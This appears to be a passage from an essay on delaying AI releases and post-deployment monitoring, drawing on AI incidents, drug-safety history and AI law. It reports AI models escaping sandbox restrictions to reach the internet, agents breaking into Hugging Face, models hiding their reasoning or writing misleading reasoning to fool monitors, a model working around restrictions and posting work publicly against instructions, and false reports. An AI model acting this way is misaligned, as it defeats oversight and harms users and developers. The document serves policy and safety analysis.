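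A model can also do harm before it is released to the public. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent, which was in training and not supposed to have internet access, found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and that it now requires the environments where it trains its leading models to be cut off from the internet.

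Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. These incidents suggest that the bar for internal use should be high as well. Training and testing can have irreversible effects outside the company long before a model is released.

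By November some staff doubted that waiting would be enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who describe a debate at both companies about whether to stop releasing their most capable models publicly, or even to stop training new ones. The sources said that some models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy monitors. If so, further tests may reveal little, and waiting is less useful. That strengthens the case for restricting or abandoning a system as much as the case for releasing it. Other insiders think the problem can be fixed. Mills also describes a middle course in which companies keep the full models to themselves and sell products based on them for work in fields such as science and mathematics.

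### Waiting while rivals go ahead

A company that waits alone may prevent very little. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

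A competitor can remove the benefit of waiting. If a rival is about to release a system just as dangerous, and that release alone would bring the 10 per cent chance of losing 100, Anthropic would bear the losses from waiting without reducing the risk. This assumes the harm is the same whoever releases first. GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports, for example, are a fault in one model, and OpenAI could protect its own users from them whatever other companies did. Two dangerous systems may also do more damage than one. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for dangers from a capability that several companies are about to reach, and much weaker for faults in a particular product.

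Even so, Anthropic has since chosen to wait in some ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also announced in the essay that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted by KTVU).

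The training delay should be judged mainly as time for repairs. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, and that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of these were serious.

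Amodei also wants the law to make every leading developer wait. He proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop its next leading models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. A legal requirement fits the argument from competition, since each company would lose less of its market position if its competitors had to wait too, though companies outside the law's reach could still go ahead.

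The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unconvinced that Anthropic's approach is enough. He objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He also thinks that by racing to build superintelligence while trying to set an example, Anthropic encourages other companies to race. If he is right, the six weeks address the faults Anthropic knows how to fix but do little about the largest danger.

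Diario TI reports that Amodei calls the measures experiments and does not promise to keep them permanently. That makes them easy to correct, as Collingridge would have wanted, but it also lets the company drop them when they become expensive. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market eleven days before the essay appeared, and its new shareholders will bear part of the cost of any delay. If these are experiments, the most useful result Anthropic could publish is what it found during each 14-day wait that its earlier tests had missed. Repeatedly finding nothing would be a reason to shorten the waits or use better tests, while a serious fault found on the thirteenth day would justify waiting longer.

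## What monitoring after release can and cannot detect

Some faults appear only after many people have used a system for a long time. A company won't find these by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model, so it has to look for them after release. What it finds will depend on the evidence people collect and on whether the harm looks different from problems people already had.

### Three kinds of evidence

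*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the evidence from monitoring into three kinds. Integration information shows which products and industries use a model. Usage information shows what people do with those products. Impact and incident information shows what happens as a result, such as an injury, a near miss or a change in employment.

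Different parties hold each kind of information. Suppose the algebra tutor's maker rents its model from a larger AI company, as the language-learning firm Duolingo has done with OpenAI's GPT-4. The larger company knows how many requests come from the tutor and from every other product that uses the model. The tutor's maker knows what pupils typed, and the school knows their marks. A parent may be the only person who knows that her son has stopped seeing his friends.

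Stein and colleagues want governments to connect these records. If several parents reported that the tutor had given bad medical advice, a regulator would need usage data to learn how many pupils ask for such advice, and integration data to learn which other products might have the same fault. Companies have little incentive to share this information, partly because figures on usage by industry could show competitors where to find customers.

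The same records could reveal benefits. But the methods are immature, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and workshops with about 200 outside experts, and one gap it lists is the lack of agreed measures of how AI benefits people.

### Studying use without reading conversations

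Pupils tell an AI tutor things they would not want its maker to read. Stein and colleagues mention two ways around this problem. Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, as the WildChat researchers did, or use software that reports patterns without showing anyone the conversations.

*Clio* (2024), by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, describes software of this sort. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group, such as "help with quadratic equations". The software discards groups with too few users, because a description of one or two people might identify them. Another check removes descriptions that still contain private details, so the analyst sees only general descriptions and counts. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476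 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

That is enough to learn what most people use a chatbot for. But the rule that protects a recognisable pupil also discards the first few cases of a new harm, so a company needs other ways to catch rare events. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommends that developers also draw on users' complaints, news reports and incident databases, and set thresholds at which software alerts staff.

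Alerts about rare events are mostly false, even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose one session in a million is harmful, and the monitor catches every harmful session but also flags one harmless session in 1,000. In 100 million sessions, it will flag 100 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so staff will find one real case in about 1,000 alerts. They can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will probably miss some real cases.

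### What makes a harm stand out

A new kind of injury can stand out after a few cases. Suppose one person in a million normally develops a condition each year, and three of the tutor's 100,000 pupils develop it within a year. Without the tutor, the expected number of cases would be 0.1, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 6,500. That is a strong reason to investigate, although a company that watches thousands of conditions will sometimes see such a cluster by chance.

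A small rise in a common trouble is far harder to detect. Let p₁ be the yearly rate among people who do not use a product and p₂ the rate among those who do. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if the product makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size. If an event happens to 1 person in 1,000 a year and the product raises that rate by 5 per cent, p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.00105. The study then needs about 6.4 million people in each group.

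| Rise in an event that strikes 1 in 1,000 a year | Extra cases per million users a year | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 6.4 million |
| 10% | 100 | 1.6 million |
| 50% | 500 | 78,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 23,500 |

Halving a small effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, because that number depends on the square of the difference between the rates. A small effect can still hurt many people. If 100 million people used a chatbot that raised the rate by 5 per cent, 5,000 more of them would suffer the event each year, and hardly any of them would have a reason to blame the chatbot.

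A large AI company has enough users for this study, but it lacks 6.4 million similar people who don't use its product. If lonely people chat more and were already 5 per cent more likely to suffer the event, the study would show the same rise even if the chatbot had no effect. Adding more people would not correct this error.

### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused limb malformations that were otherwise so rare that many doctors had never seen one. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz asked the mothers of affected babies what they had taken, and in November 1961 he warned the company, which withdrew the drug in Germany within two weeks. In December the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that he had seen severe malformations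 in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He put the usual rate of abnormalities at about 1.5 per cent.

Few harms are easier to detect than this one, yet detecting it took four years, during which the drug injured about 10,000 children. A handful of cases is enough to reveal a harm only if someone collects them and looks for what they have in common.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck began selling as Vioxx in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so doctors had little reason to suspect a painkiller when a patient had one. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, 0.4 per cent of those taking rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 per cent of those taking another painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial couldn't show whether this was true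 because nobody in it took a placebo.

In a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar clotting problem, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after these results. The trial could detect the harm with only about 2,600 patients because rofecoxib nearly doubled a fairly common risk. It would almost certainly have missed a 5 per cent rise in that risk.

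### How often approved drugs turn out to have problems

Most of the trials that support a drug's approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, The Hospitalist reports. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of 1,000 patients had could still affect 3 in every 1,000 people who take the drug.

In a 2017 study of how often problems appear after release, Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. These were 183 conventional drugs and 39 biologics, which are medicines made from living cells, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017). The study counted three kinds of safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent warning on a drug's label) and an FDA safety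 communication.

A study of FDA-approved drugs found that 32 per cent had at least one significant safety event after approval. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) gives the total as 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Withdrawals are rare over longer periods too. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites a figure of less than 2 per cent of the new drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011. So what regulators learn after approval mostly changes how doctors use a drug.

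The 32 per cent figure includes only problems that somebody found. Downing told Brennan that the study could not show whether regulators were finding the right number of them. The figure also depends on what counts as a problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, but its count included ordinary new warnings on the label.

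These percentages don't carry over to AI, but the time drug problems take to appear is more instructive. Pharmacy Times' *FDA-Approved Drugs Need Continued Safety Monitoring* (2017) reports that the first safety event came about four years after approval on average. A drug stays the same over those years, whereas OpenAI released four successive GPT-5 models in about seven months, so researchers who find a harm that appears slowly will struggle to tell which version caused it.

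### OpenAI's long-running model

Close monitoring can find some faults within weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company built to work on hard problems by itself for long periods. OpenAI allowed limited use of the model inside the company and watched what it did.

Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's tests before this internal release had not revealed the problem. OpenAI's safeguards also checked actions one at a time, and in some cases each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence led to something the user would not have approved.

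OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model became worse at retaining its instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the missed cases minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

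OpenAI was admitting that its own tests had failed, so its account is good evidence that early use can reveal faults that tests miss. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the same kinds of failure it had used to design them. It did not publish the number of sessions, failures or false alarms, and it alone judged which failures were minor. The users were also its own staff, so it could ask them about anything odd and end their access at once, which is closer monitoring than a company can give millions of customers.

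### What the law requires

Manufacturers of drugs and medical devices must systematically collect evidence about their products once they are in use, a practice called post-market monitoring. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act extends this duty to developers of high-risk AI systems, who must follow a written plan and analyse how each system performs throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report any serious incident to the authorities in the country where it happened and to investigate the cause.

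The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, but the rules that define high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education. For AI built into products such as toys and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, so in practice they take effect on those later dates. They may never cover a chatbot that only explains algebra, but they probably will cover one that assesses pupils and uses the results to steer their learning.

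Since August 2025, the EU has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also promise to monitor their models after release. California and New York have passed their own laws for developers of the most advanced models.

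| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
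| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours |

These deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company that hardly looks for incidents will therefore have few to report and will seldom be late. Article 72 and the code reduce this problem by requiring companies to look for incidents.

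The reporting rules also leave out most slow or widespread harms. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that existing policies tend to target acute risks. Their example is the EU code, which concentrates on serious incidents and malfunctions and pays less attention to the combined effect of many biased answers. If the tutor made every pupil in a country slightly worse at algebra, none of the four rules would clearly require a report.

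### Slow effects and comparison groups

A program that checks a chatbot tutor's replies one by one could find nothing wrong with any of them while pupils were forgetting how to work alone. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCLE*, point out that over-reliance on chatbots develops through repeated use rather than from any single reply. In their example of a classroom chatbot, they would first ask teachers and school leaders what worries them, then turn a worry such as "pupils will stop making their own judgements" into behaviour that observers can record over time.

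Observers also need something to compare that behaviour with. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher during practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower when all the pupils took an exam without AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this loss.

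A company with only the chatbot's logs would have seen pupils solving more problems. The experiment revealed the harm only because it included an exam and classes that had never used AI. It covered only a few lessons, so it can't show what years of use would do.

A study like this needs far fewer people than a study of rare events. To detect a tutor that cut the pass rate from 60 to 57 per cent, the same formula gives about 4,200 pupils in each group, though the real number would be higher because pupils in one class share a teacher. Keeping a group without AI is harder. A government could randomly choose which schools get the tutor first and compare their results with those of the schools still waiting. It would have to do so early, because once most pupils have a chatbot on their phones, the waiting schools are no longer a group without AI.

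### Private logs and missing totals

Outsiders often have to rely on published incidents, but they can learn little from a count of incidents without knowing how much the system was used. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem using self-driving cars. American companies must report certain crashes to the government, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. Researchers could compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers because they had data on 7.14 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver. The comparison still depended on how closely the roads and conditions matched for the cars and the people.

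Chatbots present the same difficulty. Suppose journalists find 20 serious incidents involving a chatbot with 100 million users and five involving a rival with 5 million. The first chatbot will get the worse headlines, although the rival's rate per user is five times as high. Only the companies know how many people use each product for the purpose that led to the incidents, and they have an interest in the result.

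In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) compare how much of an AI system different groups can see. Outside auditors and regulators usually get only part of the access that a company's own staff have, while independent researchers and users can only enter a prompt and read the reply. Users may still notice failures that staff miss, so Vadlamani and colleagues want all these groups to take part in auditing.

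That works only if the company shares some of its monitoring data, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers disclose little of it. Stein and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary requests. They warn that companies on good terms with a government may supply the most data, which would give the government a skewed picture. Their stronger option is a law like the one that lets Britain's statistics office compel businesses to answer its surveys.

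### When detection comes too late to help

When a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines, so no single organisation has all the logs. Stein and colleagues note that large cloud companies still host many of these models and could supply some data, but this data would miss private users, who may include the people with the most to hide. The company also can't recall the weights, so even clear evidence of harm can only help other people protect themselves and inform the decision about the next model.

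Some harms are over before anyone can respond. OpenAI's long-running model once posted its work on a public website, although the user had told it to share the work only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Little harm came of it, but a leaked password or a dangerous recipe would have spread in the same way. In another case, OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A report due in 15 days may help a government prevent the next incident, but stopping one in progress requires a monitor that can interrupt the system, as OpenAI's new one can. False alarms from such a monitor do more harm than those from one that only reports, because each one halts somebody's legitimate work. OpenAI says the first version of its monitor was deliberately cautious and that it has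 since been tuning it to cut unnecessary interruptions.

Monitoring also achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. When the Surgeon General's committee asked for more research on leaded petrol, the industry went on selling it. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report leads to a standard corrective action. EU authorities will be able to order a company to withdraw a dangerous high-risk system. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for failing to report an incident, but it does not let the office that receives the reports halt a model.

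An investigator can still be useful without that power. The US National Transportation Safety Board can't order an airline to change anything, but regulators and companies adopt most of its recommendations. Stein and colleagues credit accident investigations by such boards with sharp falls in transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. The US board publishes its findings and names the companies involved, so an airline that ignores it has to explain itself to passengers. California plans to publish only anonymised yearly summaries of its AI incidents, so customers won't be able to learn from them whose model failed.
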